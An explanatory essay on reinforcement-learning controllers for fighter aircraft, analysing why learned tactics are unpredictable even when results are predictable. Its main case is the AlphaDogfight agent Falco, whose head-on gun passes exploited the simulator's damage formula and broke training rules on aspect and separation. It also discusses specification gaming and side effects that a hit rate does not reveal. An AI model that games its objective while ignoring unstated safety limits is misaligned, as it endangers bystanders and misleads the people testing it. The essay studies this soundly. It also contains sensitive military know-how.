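# Predictable Ends and Unpredictable Means in Military Controllers Trained by Reinforcement Learning

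## How a result can be predictable when the actions are not

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error, making behaviour that earns more reward more likely. Engineers have used it to train controllers that fly fighter aircraft in mock combat, at first in simulators and since 2022 in a real jet. They give the controller an objective, such as hitting an opponent with the gun, but do not specify the manoeuvres, which it learns during training. As a result, they can be quite sure that the controller will win a given fight even when they are quite unsure what it will do to win.

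Here, the *end* is the result the builders want from the controller, such as a hit on a target. The *means* are the manoeuvres, positions, timing and tactics that lead to that result.

### How reinforcement learning works

In a simulated dogfight, the controller might receive an *observation* ten times a second, a list of numbers for its own speed, height and attitude and for the opponent's position. It responds with an *action*, which sets the stick, throttle and trigger. The *policy* is the learned rule that chooses an action for each observation, and in current systems it is usually a neural network with a great many adjustable numbers. After each action, the simulator moves both aircraft forward by a tenth of a second, and a formula called the *reward function* scores the result. It might add 1 for scoring a hit, subtract 1 for taking one, and add small amounts for keeping the nose pointed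 at the opponent. An *episode* is one run, from the opening positions to a kill, a crash or the end of the clock.

An untrained network flies more or less at random, and mostly into the ground. But some of its random episodes go less badly than others, and after each batch the training algorithm adjusts the network so that the actions that came before higher scores become more probable. After millions of episodes the flying can be very good. The quantity that the algorithm pushes up is the expected total reward of an episode:

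J = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less, and E is the average over everything that chance and the opponent might do.

That line does not mention any manoeuvre. A climbing turn affects the training only through the rewards that follow it. If two quite different ways of flying earn the same total reward, the total gives no basis for favouring either, even if an instructor would strongly object to one of them.

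A fixed simulated opponent is easy to write, but the policy may learn only how to beat that one. A common remedy is *self-play*, in which the policy trains against current and earlier copies of itself, so that its opponents improve as it does. Shield AI, an American company that makes software for flying military aircraft, uses a similar method. *Autonomy for the World*, the company's case study of its work on fighters, describes a league in which the best agents meet steadily stronger opponents over millions of simulated dogfights a day. Pure self-play includes no human flying unless the designers add some, so nothing in the process encourages the policy to adopt the habits of human pilots.

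There is also a gap between the objective in the designer's mind and the reward function. The designer may want the controller to win as a good pilot would, without ramming anyone, and in a way that would still work in a war. The reward function is a few lines of arithmetic, and it is the only statement of the objective that training uses. Whatever the designer meant but did not write down has no effect on the policy. (When a policy scores well on the formula and fails to do what its author wanted, researchers call it specification gaming.)

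### AI-flown combat aircraft in late 2026

It is tempting to assume that every jet with an "AI pilot" works this way. The published record doesn't support that.

The clearest case is the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses as a test aircraft. In May 2024 the Secretary of the Air Force sat in its cockpit while software flew it in a dogfight against a crewed F-16. Shield AI says its part in that work relied on extensive reinforcement learning in simulation, used "where appropriate" alongside other techniques.

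In July 2026 the Air Force moved to more ordinary jets. DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's research agency, announced on 16 July that an AI agent was controlling an F-16 in flight tests from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The aircraft is one of a small group of F-16s modified under the VENOM programme. A pilot stays aboard to monitor the agent and can take back control with a switch. DARPA does not name a training method in the announcement. The VENOM jets now also serve a second programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, which aims at combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. DARPA's *AIR*, the official description of that programme, never mentions reinforcement learning, despite the programme's name. It refers only to "existing, maturing, and emerging algorithmic approaches" combined with feedback from human experts. The software has also flown simulated fights since 2024,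 first one against one and later two against two, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*. Engineers use the data to improve the software, which is consistent with reinforcement learning but also with many other methods.

It is even harder to tell whether reinforcement learning was used to train the drones' software. On 26 October 2026, two FQ-44As, uncrewed jets built by Anduril, carried out coordinated air combat manoeuvres over a test range in Nevada, according to *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026), an article in a Greek aviation magazine. The aircraft belong to the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is buying drones to fly alongside crewed fighters. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that they flew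 in formation and executed tactics against other aircraft beyond visual range. They ran Shield AI's Hivemind software. The company's announcement, *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026), lists what the software can do, such as rerouting around obstacles and carrying out tactics jointly with other aircraft, but does not say how it was trained. Shield AI did buy Heron Systems, which Janes describes as having applied reinforcement learning to jets and whose agent had won DARPA's simulated AlphaDogfight contest, but this does not establish how the software on the FQ-44A was trained.

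Saab, the Swedish manufacturer, comes closest to a direct answer. It announced in November 2026 that its own agents had flown the Gripen E fighter in combat trials beyond visual range. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that the agents use "various AI techniques" and learn in simulation by having their actions continuously evaluated against defined objectives. That sounds very much like reinforcement learning, although the article doesn't use the term.

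AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) reports that Saab's training academy produces reinforcement learning agents and also develops large language models, and that engineers can combine the two in hybrid agents. It is unclear which kind flew the Gripen. According to AIN, Saab's new computing centre can run a one-hour flight test a billion times in the time its older machines needed to run it 1,200 times.

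### Two forecasts and their entropies

How predictable something is depends on who is forecasting it. Here the forecaster is a designer, tester or commander on the controller's own side who knows the controller and the situation reasonably well. Before an engagement, the forecaster assigns probabilities to whole courses of action and to results. This section concerns the case where the probabilities for actions are spread thinly over many courses of action, while those for results are concentrated on the one the builders want.

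Entropy puts numbers on "spread" and "piled up". If the possibilities have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. If a forecaster thinks the controller is equally likely to use any of ten manoeuvres, and that each succeeds 95% of the time, the choice of manoeuvre has an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, but the result has an entropy of only 0.29 bits. If the controller is replaced with a random mover that picks from the same ten manoeuvres but flies them so badly that each has a 50% chance of success, the entropy of the choice is still 3.32 bits, but the entropy of the result rises to one bit, the maximum for two outcomes.

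| Controller | Bits about the means | Bits about the result | Bits about the result after seeing the manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scripted manoeuvre, 95% success | 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Ten manoeuvres, each 95% | 3.32 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Ten manoeuvres, nine certain to succeed and one at even odds | 3.32 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Random mover, ten manoeuvres, each 50% | 3.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The third row has the same first two numbers as the second, because nine manoeuvres that always win and one that wins half the time also average 95%. But all of the failures in the third row come from that one manoeuvre. A tester who sorted the results by manoeuvre, instead of only counting wins, would find the weakness and could perhaps remove it.

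Entropy does not distinguish success from failure. A controller that fails 95% of the time has the same entropy, 0.29 bits, as one that succeeds 95% of the time, so a predictable end has to mean high confidence in the *intended* result. Entropy also depends on how finely the forecaster divides the possibilities. Splitting each of the ten manoeuvres into equally likely left-handed and right-handed versions adds one bit to the entropy of the means, although nothing about the aircraft has changed. The figures are therefore useful mainly for comparing controllers under one fixed list of possibilities.

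A controller's actions can be hard to predict even when its policy is deterministic, meaning that the same observations always produce the same actions. An engineer with a copy of the policy and a good simulator can run it many times to narrow the forecast of its actions, perhaps by a lot. But the engineer cannot know the exact sequence of observations in a real fight in advance, because it depends partly on the opponent and small early differences lead to large ones later. The forecast also becomes less precise whenever conditions move away from those in the simulator.

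### Vingean uncertainty

Vingean uncertainty means being confident of the result of a capable agent's actions while unsure what those actions will be. It is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincingly about characters much more intelligent than himself. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains the idea with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have foreseen its moves unaided, but they still knew that it would steer towards positions in which it won.

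The entry then uses a thought experiment to isolate the source of this confidence. At every turn, an observer assigns a probability to each move that Deep Blue might make. A second player, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from those probabilities. The observer's forecast of the next move at any given turn is the same for both players, but the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

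An observer should therefore draw opposite conclusions from a surprising move in the two games. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest after a deep search, so a move that looks poor to the observer is most likely better than it looks, and the observer should expect to lose by more than before. When RandomBlue makes the same move, it has picked a bad option at random, and the observer should expect to win sooner.

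RandomBlue has exactly the same list of probable moves as Deep Blue, so that list cannot justify confidence in the result. The confidence has to come from separate evidence that the player is competent. For Deep Blue, that evidence was its record of games and its programmers' understanding of how the search worked. Nobody wrote the rule that a policy trained by reinforcement learning follows, so its developers understand less about how it works, and most of the evidence has to come from test results.

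Shield AI set benchmarks to help decide when an agent was ready to fly the X-62A. The agent was expected to get a kill in more than 90% of the matches it began on the offensive and to be killed in fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. In The War Zone's interview *The Revolution Of AI-Enabled Autonomous Piloting With Shield AI’s Brandon Tseng*, Tseng, the company's co-founder, said the fighter agent succeeded in 99.9% of engagements and called it superhuman. He did not specify the opponents or the conditions, so the figure is hard to use.

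If a series of independent trials produces no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of trials, at the usual 95% confidence level. Supporting a 99.9% success rate therefore takes about 3,000 engagements without a loss, which is a trivial number in simulation but a very large one in the air. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the X-62A completed 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights in April 2026. Even if no attempt failed, 27 successes cannot rule out a failure rate of one in ten. Confidence in the result therefore depends heavily on the simulator, and Shield AI lists among its main lessons that simulation and real flight do not match one to one. Part of the difference is the information available to the agent. The DARPA manager of the VENOM tests told Aerospace America that earlier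 agents on the X-62A had "perfect" information and dealt with simulations instead of live sensors. The April intercepts used a live infrared sensor.

Arbital notes that Vingean uncertainty can also fail to apply in a domain so simple and closed that the best play is already known. Noughts and crosses is one such domain. Some military tasks come fairly close. Engineers have long had a near-optimal steering law for hitting a target that flies straight and level, and a well-trained interceptor would probably steer in a similar way. The means become hard to predict when the target dodges, when there are several targets, or when the defender can choose where to wait.

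### Hard to predict without being better

An agent can be hard to predict simply because it searches among options that people rarely consider, even without the superior skill seen in the chess example.

Suppose a trained controller and an experienced pilot are equally good, each winning half of their fights against the other. An observer may still find the pilot far easier to predict. Pilots learn from instructors and manuals, follow safety rules in training, feel the strain of hard turns, and want to survive. These constraints rule out many options before a pilot starts to think. A policy that has learned by self-play in a simulator has none of them unless someone has built them in. It may settle on a style that no air force teaches, and that style may be no more effective than the familiar one.

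A forecaster who lists the ten manoeuvres in the textbook and leaves 2% for "anything else" is confidently wrong, not just ignorant, if the controller does something else. The surprise is then −log₂ 0.02, or 5.6 bits, compared with 3.32 bits for any one of ten equally likely manoeuvres. After a few such surprises, a sensible forecaster moves more probability to "anything else" and ends up with the spread-out forecast.

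Deep Blue's opponent could infer that an odd move was probably a good one, but that inference is also much weaker here. When an agent of about human strength makes a strange manoeuvre, it may be an improvement that people have overlooked, or a quirk left over from training that happens to be harmless against the usual opponents. Only a record of results can show which it is. The distinction matters in practice because people easily take "nobody expected that" as praise.

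### Other reasons why an action may be unpredictable

Designers sometimes randomise on purpose. A goalkeeper should not be able to guess where the penalty will go, and a convoy should not sail at the same hour every day. Here the designer wrote the menu and set the odds, can inspect every item on it in advance, and withholds from the adversary only which one will come up. With a learned tactic the menu itself may contain items that nobody on either side has looked at. (The two can overlap. Training may produce a policy that mixes its actions at random, since being readable is a weakness against an opponent who learns.)

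Sensor noise is a more mundane source of unpredictability. Identical situations produce slightly different readings, and the controller responds differently. Better sensors or smarter filtering reduce this variation, but they would not help a forecaster predict the tactics of a controller whose readings are already perfect.

A malfunction, such as a frozen control surface, a software fault, or input unlike anything in the policy's training data, makes both the actions and the result unpredictable. Under Vingean uncertainty, by contrast, an observer can be surprised by the actions and still be confident in the result. In the first few seconds, a safety pilot who sees the nose swing in an unexpected direction may be unable to tell a brilliant manoeuvre from a malfunction, and by the time the result is clear it may be too late to intervene. The forecaster's general confidence in the controller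 helps somewhat, but it comes from past tests, and the pilot has to judge whether current conditions still resemble them.

### Ends and means at different levels

Whether something is an end or a means depends on the level at which someone describes the flight. A pull on the stick is a means to a tight turn, the turn is a means to winning the engagement, and winning is a means to the mission, which might be to keep enemy fighters away from a tanker. The turn and the win are therefore both ends and means, depending on whether they are considered in relation to the step before or the step after.

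Industry also divides this hierarchy in two. *Beyond the Airframe* (Bradley, 2026), by a former F-16 pilot now at Shield AI, separates platform autonomy, which keeps the jet stable and airworthy, from mission autonomy, which makes the tactical decisions. The US Air Force now buys the two separately. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot gave the FQ-44 "high-level directives" in October 2026. For that pilot, the end is the result the directive specifies, and everything the FQ-44 does to achieve it is the means. British military doctrine defines autonomy by a similar contrast, between predictable overall activity and unpredictable individual actions.

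A controller can be predictable at one level and unpredictable at the next, whether the next level is higher or lower. An engineer may know for certain that the flight computer will keep the wings within their load limits, have no idea which way the aircraft will turn in twenty seconds, and be 95% sure that it will win the duel. Even then, the engineer may not be able to predict whether the tanker it is protecting will survive. A fighter that wins every duel by chasing its opponents over the horizon leaves the tanker undefended, and an enemy who notices this can send a decoy.

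A claim that the end is predictable therefore needs to specify the level, such as the duel or the mission. The safest choice is usually the level at which the reward was calculated and testers counted wins, because training increased that quantity and tests measured it. If a controller was trained and tested on duels, the results directly support predictions about duels, but predicting mission success also requires assuming that winning duels is what the mission needs.

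### What a predicted result leaves open

A course of action has many properties, including how long it takes, how much fuel it uses, what ground it passes over, how close it comes to other aircraft, and where its missed shots go. Whether it achieves the intended result is another. Predicting that result gives information about the other properties only so far as they correlate with success.

Suppose that three of the ten manoeuvres carry the fight low over a village and seven do not, and that each still succeeds 95% of the time. The forecaster is 95% sure of a hit but puts the chance of endangering the village at 30%. The uncertainty about the village is 0.88 bits, close to the 1 bit of a coin toss. Learning that the controller hit its target does not change the 30%.

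The problem is worse if the dangerous manoeuvres work slightly better. Suppose the three over the village succeed 99% of the time and the other seven a little over 93%, which keeps the average at 95%. Learning that an attack succeeded now raises the probability that the village was in danger, but only from 30% to about 31%. Continued training can have a much larger effect. If the reward function rewards hits and contains nothing about villages, training tends to shift the policy towards the three better manoeuvres, and if that shift is complete, the controller will use them every time. Success will then be *more* predictable, up from 95% to 99%, but the probability of endangering the village will have risen from 30% to 100%, and the hit rate will not reveal this.

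The X-62A flights are a mild example. Before flying, the agents had been benchmarked on kills, survival and qualities such as smooth control. But in early flights the test pilots found the AI too aggressive as it closed in for a gunshot, which made live engagements difficult. According to Shield AI, the pilots suggested a rule of thumb that tied the speed of approach to the distance from the target, the engineers built it into training, and both precision and safety improved. The original benchmarks had not settled how fast the agents would approach, and people who knew what to look for found the problem by watching. The programme had separate criteria for breaking off an exercise, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a separation of at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft. A kill rate does not show whether an agent will keep to either limit. In debriefs, pilots also judged whether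 they could anticipate and understand what the AI was doing, so the company assessed the predictability of the agents' actions separately from their success.

If the builders care about the village, they could define the end more fully, as a hit on the target with nobody else in danger. A controller that predictably achieved that end would be safe by definition. But the builders would have to think of each added condition, put it into a form that a simulator can score, and test the controller until their confidence was justified. The 95% figure for hits doesn't show that the controller meets any of these other conditions. A tactic that nobody foresaw is also likely to have side effects that nobody foresaw, so the builders won't have added conditions to rule them out.

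## Why simulated fighter pilots learned to attack head-on

From September 2019 to August 2020, DARPA ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, a competition in which eight teams trained software to fly simulated fighters against each other using only guns. The winning agent flew straight at its opponent, scored hits from the front and turned away at the last moment. American pilots are not allowed to do this in practice fights. The agent's developers had not programmed or expected the tactic, but it follows quite directly from how the simulator scored damage.

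### The trials

DARPA wanted to know whether software could learn to dogfight at all before anyone tried it on real aircraft. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator, wrote practice opponents and hosted the events, according to DeMay, White and colleagues in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022). The competing teams ranged from major defence contractors to a four-person firm, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

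At the first trial, in November 2019, the agents struggled even to fly their simulated aircraft, which were F-15s according to *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (Trevithick, 2020). By the second, in January 2020, the teams had moved to F-16s. Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme, recalled in Aviation Week's *DARPA* that pilots now saw something much like basic fighter manoeuvres, the standard turns for getting behind an opponent and staying there. The pandemic delayed the final until August and moved it online.

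Heron Systems, a company of about 30 people that Shield AI later bought, won with an agent named Falco. Brett Darcey, Heron's vice president, described the training in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020). Heron started with one reinforcement learning algorithm, but its agents stopped improving, so in early 2020 it started over with another, proximal policy optimisation. Falco learned in a league of competing agents, 102 of them according to Aviation Week, which differed in their rewards, networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. The version that Heron entered had the equivalent of 31 years of flying experience.

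On the last day of the final, Falco beat Aurora Flight Sciences by 17 kills to 2 and Lockheed Martin by 16 to 4. DeMay and colleagues credit its aggressive and highly accurate forward gun attacks. The Center for Public Integrity, a nonprofit newsroom, counted 213 kills and 16 losses for Falco over all its fights against other software.

Falco then fought a human F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft and had graduated from the Air Force's weapons instructor course. Banger flew with replica controls and a virtual-reality headset, and lost 5 to 0. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, the commander counts 15 valid uses of the gun by Falco and none by Banger.

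The first four fights ended quickly. "Standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working," Banger said between rounds (Fortune, 2020). In the fifth, he pulled hard out of the plane of the fight to avoid the early head-on passes, then took the fight down to the simulator's minimum altitude. This was sensible, since Heron's agents had flown into that floor in almost half of their defensive situations in earlier trials, Falco's lead developer, Ben Bell, told Aviation Week. Heron had since worked hard to train out this behavior, and Falco stayed above the floor. Banger lasted longer, making 9 g turns that would have exhausted a pilot in a real aircraft, but he still lost.

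### A head-on pass in numbers

The simulator had no gun in the ordinary sense. An agent did damage whenever the opponent was inside a narrow cone extending from its nose, and it had no trigger to pull. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, the Lockheed Martin team's account of its own agent, give the rule. The cone reached one degree to either side of the nose and counted only between 500 and 3,000 feet. Inside it,

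damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500

where d is the distance between the aircraft in feet. The rate is zero at 3,000 feet, rises steadily to one unit per second at 500, and drops back to zero closer in. The direction in which the opponent is facing does not appear in the formula.

Suppose two F-16s fly straight at each other at 800 feet per second each, so the gap closes at 1,600 feet per second. They cross the zone from 3,000 to 500 feet in 2500/1600, or about 1.56 seconds. The damage rate rises from zero to one during that time and averages one half, so an agent that holds its aim throughout does about 0.78 units of damage. For any closing speed v, the damage is 1250/v, so a slower pass does more.

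The traditional position behind the opponent is better for an agent that can reach it. From 1,500 feet behind, an agent does 0.6 units of damage per second, matches the damage of a whole head-on pass in 1.3 seconds, and can keep firing while the opponent cannot shoot back. But it has to win the turning fight first, and a good opponent may never let it. The head-on pass needs no positional advantage and is available almost as soon as the fight begins.

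Darcey thinks the tactic arose after the agents in Heron's league became so good at standard manoeuvres that they struggled to get a steady shot at one another, and many fights ended in draws. In this account, some agents began firing during the head-on approach and then looked for more head-on passes. They won more often, and Heron selected the winners. When an opponent declined the head-on pass, Falco could still fight conventionally by getting behind it and shooting from there.

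The drawback is that the opponent can score in the same way at the same time. If both hold perfect aim, both take 0.78 units of damage and neither gains an advantage. The outcome therefore depends on who aims better. Suppose one agent keeps the other in its cone for 90% of the pass and the other manages 60%, with that time spread evenly over the pass. The first does 0.70 units of damage and takes 0.47. If an aircraft can absorb one unit, a second pass like this destroys the agent with worse aim first.

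One degree leaves little room for error, because the cone is about 105 feet across at 3,000 feet but only 17 feet across at 500, where damage accrues fastest. Bell said Heron had emphasised smooth control, issuing about ten commands a second, while many competitors seemed to use 50. Against Lockheed Martin, both aircraft would point at each other and do damage, and Falco gained an advantage in the fractions of a second when Lockheed's nose drifted outside the cone. Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020) reports that a DARPA commentator called this "superhuman aiming ability".

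### What Lockheed Martin rewarded

Rewarding only damage teaches an untrained agent very little, because it almost never brings a two-degree cone onto a moving aircraft, so nearly all its episodes score the same. Designers usually respond with *reward shaping*, adding intermediate rewards that guide the agent towards the final objective. In a simple example from Greco (2026), an aircraft has to reach a point in space. It gets 500 for arriving and loses 500 for leaving the permitted altitudes, but it also loses a little at every step for errors in height, heading, attitude and distance, so it can learn which way to go even from a failed flight.

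Heron has described its reward shaping only loosely. Darcey said the reward depended on the angle and distance to the target, and on other quantities derived from those. Lockheed Martin published its formulas, which show how a designer's choice can encourage or discourage a head-on attack.

Its agent had three separately trained policies and a fourth network, the selector, that chose among them ten times a second. One policy aimed for what pilots call the control zone, an area behind the opponent from which the opponent cannot shake off the attacker. Pope and colleagues drew on fighter pilots' advice for its reward, which includes this term for relative position:

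r = (θ − 2) · S − θ + 1

Here θ is the angle between the agent's nose and the opponent, scaled so that 0 means pointing straight at it and 1 means pointing directly away. S is a smooth switch, close to 0 when the agent is well behind the opponent and close to 1 when it is well in front. An agent that points at its opponent from behind gets 0 − 0 + 1, or +1. One that points at it head-on gets −2 − 0 + 1, or −1. θ cancels out whenever S is 1, so this term gives an agent in front of its opponent −1 wherever its nose is pointing, whether it is meeting the opponent head-on or has the opponent behind it.

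The other two policies, an aggressive and a conservative "shooter", had no such term. In its place they had a penalty that depended only on θ, so it did not matter which way the opponent faced. All three policies also received a reward for having the opponent in their sights and a penalty for being in the opponent's. (The printed formula for that penalty contains two minus signs that cancel, which would make it a reward. The authors describe it in words as a penalty, and the design makes sense only that way.)

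The table compares two of the policies at a distance of 2,000 feet, adding up only the terms for position, aim and being in the opponent's sights.

| Situation | Control-zone policy | Conservative shooter |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent, on target | +4 | +3 |
| Head-on, on target, opponent off target | +2 | +3 |
| Head-on, both on target | −1 | 0 |
| Opponent behind and on target | −4 | −4 |

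The control-zone policy earns twice as much reward for a shot from behind as for a clean shot from the front. The shooter policies earn the same for both, so their only reason to prefer attacking from behind is that an opponent cannot aim backwards. Pope and colleagues report that the shooters learned to attack from all sides, including head-on, and attribute this to the lack of extra reward for shots from behind.

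The selector's reward ignored the opponent's heading as well. Lockheed's complete agent also beat Banger 5 to 0, with aggressive shots from the front and the side. The two companies trained their agents separately, and both agents used head-on attacks successfully in the same simulator, so the tactic is probably not just a quirk of Heron's training.

Against Falco, though, Lockheed's agent usually lost the first exchange. It landed 7% more shots in total, but from further away, where each did less damage. It also seemed to break off its attack at about 800 feet to set up the next pass, while Falco continued to attack. In the pass worked out above, the stretch from 800 to 500 feet is 12% of the distance but accounts for 0.18 of the 0.78 units of damage, so an agent that breaks off at 800 feet gives up 23% of the available damage.

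Pope and colleagues suspect that this habit came from a training shortcut. They had given the aircraft ten times the normal health so that fights would last longer and produce more shooting to learn from. An agent that expects a long fight has less reason to finish it quickly. The published formulas suggest a second cause. The reward for having the opponent in one's sights applied in full only from somewhat above 1,000 feet to somewhat below 2,900, and at 800 feet it was about 2% of its full value. The penalty for being in the opponent's sights stayed almost at full strength down to about 500 feet. So at 800 feet Lockheed's agent had almost nothing to gain from shooting and a lot to lose from being shot at, even though the simulator's damage rate at that distance was close to its highest.

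The organisers knew that reward shaping could go wrong. DeMay and colleagues warn that it tends to encourage behaviours that are "often unintended or not in the spirit of the game". They add that it can keep an agent from finding the best policy, because the developer has specified part of the solution in advance. Lockheed's early break-off looks like an example of the second problem.

Falco's head-on attack earned a large reward under the organisers' own damage formula, even without shaping, so it seems mostly wrong to call it unintended behaviour caused by shaping. None of Heron's extra rewards that Darcey described discouraged the attack either. A reward for getting behind the opponent might have suppressed it, and Falco would probably have done worse in the tournament as a result.

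### Why pilots do not practise it

Pilots know they could shoot at an oncoming aircraft, but American training rules forbid it. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022) requires attackers to stop any gun attack within 9,000 feet if the aspect exceeds 135 degrees. Aspect is the angle from the target's tail, so 180 degrees is directly head-on and the rule covers the 45 degrees on either side of the target's nose. Aircraft must also normally stay at least 500 feet apart. After the 2020 final, Javorsek cited the 135-degree and 500-foot limits and said both aircraft in the simulation were routinely breaking them.

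The U.S. Navy's older ban appears in *Introduction to ACM* (1998), a guide to air combat manoeuvring for the T-45 training jet. The guide prohibits head-on gun attacks and sets a minimum range of 1,000 feet for tracking a target with the gun. A Navy training squadron's briefing explains that breaking off at 1,000 feet ensures that the aircraft pass 500 feet apart.

Head-on attacks risk a collision. At a closing speed of 1,600 feet per second, aircraft 1,000 feet apart meet in about 0.6 seconds, and aircraft 500 feet apart meet in about 0.3. Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of its opponent, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Flying this close would be dangerous even in a real war, according to the same report, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly through the wreckage and lose an engine.

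The shot is also hard for a human pilot. The squadron commander writing in The War Zone estimated that a head-on pass gives a pilot about three seconds to track, judge and shoot while avoiding the other aircraft, and called it a low-probability shot even without the ban. Pilots also lack the habit because they cannot practise the shot. Banger told Aviation Week that the training rules had made him uncomfortable putting his aircraft where it might hit something, and that the AI could exploit this.

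The simulator removed most of these difficulties. Its agents received the exact position, speed and attitude of the opponent, with no sensor noise. Real bullets take time to arrive, so a pilot has to aim ahead of a crossing target, but in the trials pointing at the target was enough. Pope and colleagues mention only two ways for an aircraft to lose health, being in the opponent's cone and going below 1,000 feet. Collisions and debris are not on the list. (DARPA's later X-62A programme, which made 21 test flights according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*, did enforce a minimum separation.)

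Defeat also carried little penalty in the tournament. In Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, Bell said that Falco gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and limiting its own risk. It would take a 51% chance of a kill going into a neutral merge, the moment when two fighters meet with neither at an advantage.

A simplified version of that rule shows how much the weights matter. Let a kill score 1 and a loss score −w, and let p be the probability that the attack ends in a kill rather than a loss. Attacking is worthwhile when p is greater than w/(1 + w). The threshold is 50% when w = 1, which is right for a tournament that counts kills and losses equally, and 90% when w = 9. An air force would have good reason to choose the higher threshold, because a jet that accepted ten fights in a row at 51% would have about one chance in 840 of surviving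 them all. Bell said that Heron could adjust the agent to give its own safety more weight, but also that a tactic can frighten pilots and still be effective.

### In what sense nobody foresaw it

Darcey said that Heron never told its agent to shoot on the way in and did not know beforehand that it would. Expert advice would not necessarily have helped. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, another competitor, learned from interviews with fighter pilots that it was critical to get behind the opponent and stay there (GTRI, 2020). Its agent finished sixth. The advice may well have been sound for real dogfights, but the winning agent in this simulator attacked head-on.

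But the Navy already knew of the tactic and had banned it in writing more than twenty years earlier. The agents showed that it worked very well in this setting, for a pilot with perfect information, very steady aim and no fear of collision.

A forecaster could also have predicted the head-on attack. The damage formula ignores the opponent's heading, an approaching opponent is easy to point at, and multiplying 1.56 seconds by an average rate of one half requires no flying skill. In this respect, Falco is rather different from Deep Blue. Predicting Falco's opening mainly required reading the scoring rule and working out what it would reward if the usual rules of practice combat did not apply.

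That is easier to say with hindsight. The arithmetic shows that a head-on pass earns a lot of reward, but not that it is the best plan. Whether it was the best plan depended on how often good agents could get behind each other and whether one of them could aim better than the rest. Heron learned both by training agents and counting wins. The exact path of a fight also remained hard to predict. A careful reader of the formula could still have warned that agents had a decent chance of attacking from the front and passing dangerously close.

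After the final, Javorsek, one of the people in charge, said that there had been "some peculiar behaviours" and that Falco might have exploited "some weird digital artefact" that gave it an advantage, according to Verdict. Without tests under more realistic conditions, he could not tell how much of that advantage would remain outside the simulator.

Banger had watched the earlier matches, the Center for Public Integrity reports, and went in with evasive manoeuvres meant to counter Falco's head-on attack. He lost all five fights even though he could predict roughly what Falco would do at the start of each one, so surprise does not explain his defeat. Five fights is a small sample, however. An agent that lost 45% of the time would still win five in a row about once in twenty attempts.

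In early 2021 a gamer called Sungho, who played as "Ace", earned five fights against Falco by winning a dogfighting tournament. He lost the first several but scored one kill, the first by any human against Falco, according to Overt Defense's *Gamer Pilot Scores Kill on Alpha Dogfight Trial Winner AI Falco* (2021). Heron credited his ability to adapt and learn during the match, which its agent lacked, and said a best of seven would have been interesting.

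## Unforeseen tactics in games, simulations and drone tests

Learning programs surprised their designers long before Falco flew head-on at its opponents. A tactic is *unforeseen* if the designers neither specified nor expected it, whether or not other people already knew of it. Anyone with the code and reward function can check whether the designers specified a tactic, but it is much harder to establish whether they expected it, because designers rarely write down their expectations before training.

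The best evidence comes from two cases in which someone made a forecast before the surprise, though the technology in both is now obsolete.

### Two surprises with a forecast on record

In July 1981, players of the science-fiction war game Traveller met in San Mateo, California, for a national championship. Each player designed a fleet of up to 100 ships on a budget of a trillion credits. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, entered a fleet he had developed with his program EURISKO. The program used heuristic search, not reinforcement learning. It altered a fleet, simulated a battle between two versions, and turned the differences between winner and loser into rules of thumb for the next design. It ran some 10,000 of these battles, according to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984).

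Lenat (1983) recounts in *EURISKO* that the game's designers had modelled it mathematically, and that their computer runs had convinced them the best fleet had about 20 enormous ships. Most entrants brought similar fleets, and Lenat had started EURISKO with one. The program ended with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and fitted with many small weapons. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost 5. After five exchanges, the opponent had no ships left and EURISKO still had about 45.

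The English engineer Frederick Lanchester had worked out the principle behind this around the First World War. When every ship can fire at every other, a fleet's strength is the effectiveness of one ship multiplied by the square of the number of ships. In that first exchange, each enemy ship sank 0.75 ships on average and each of EURISKO's sank 0.05, so an enemy ship was about 14 times as effective. But EURISKO had 4.8 times as many ships, which gave it an advantage of 23 times (4.8 squared) and more than made up for the difference.

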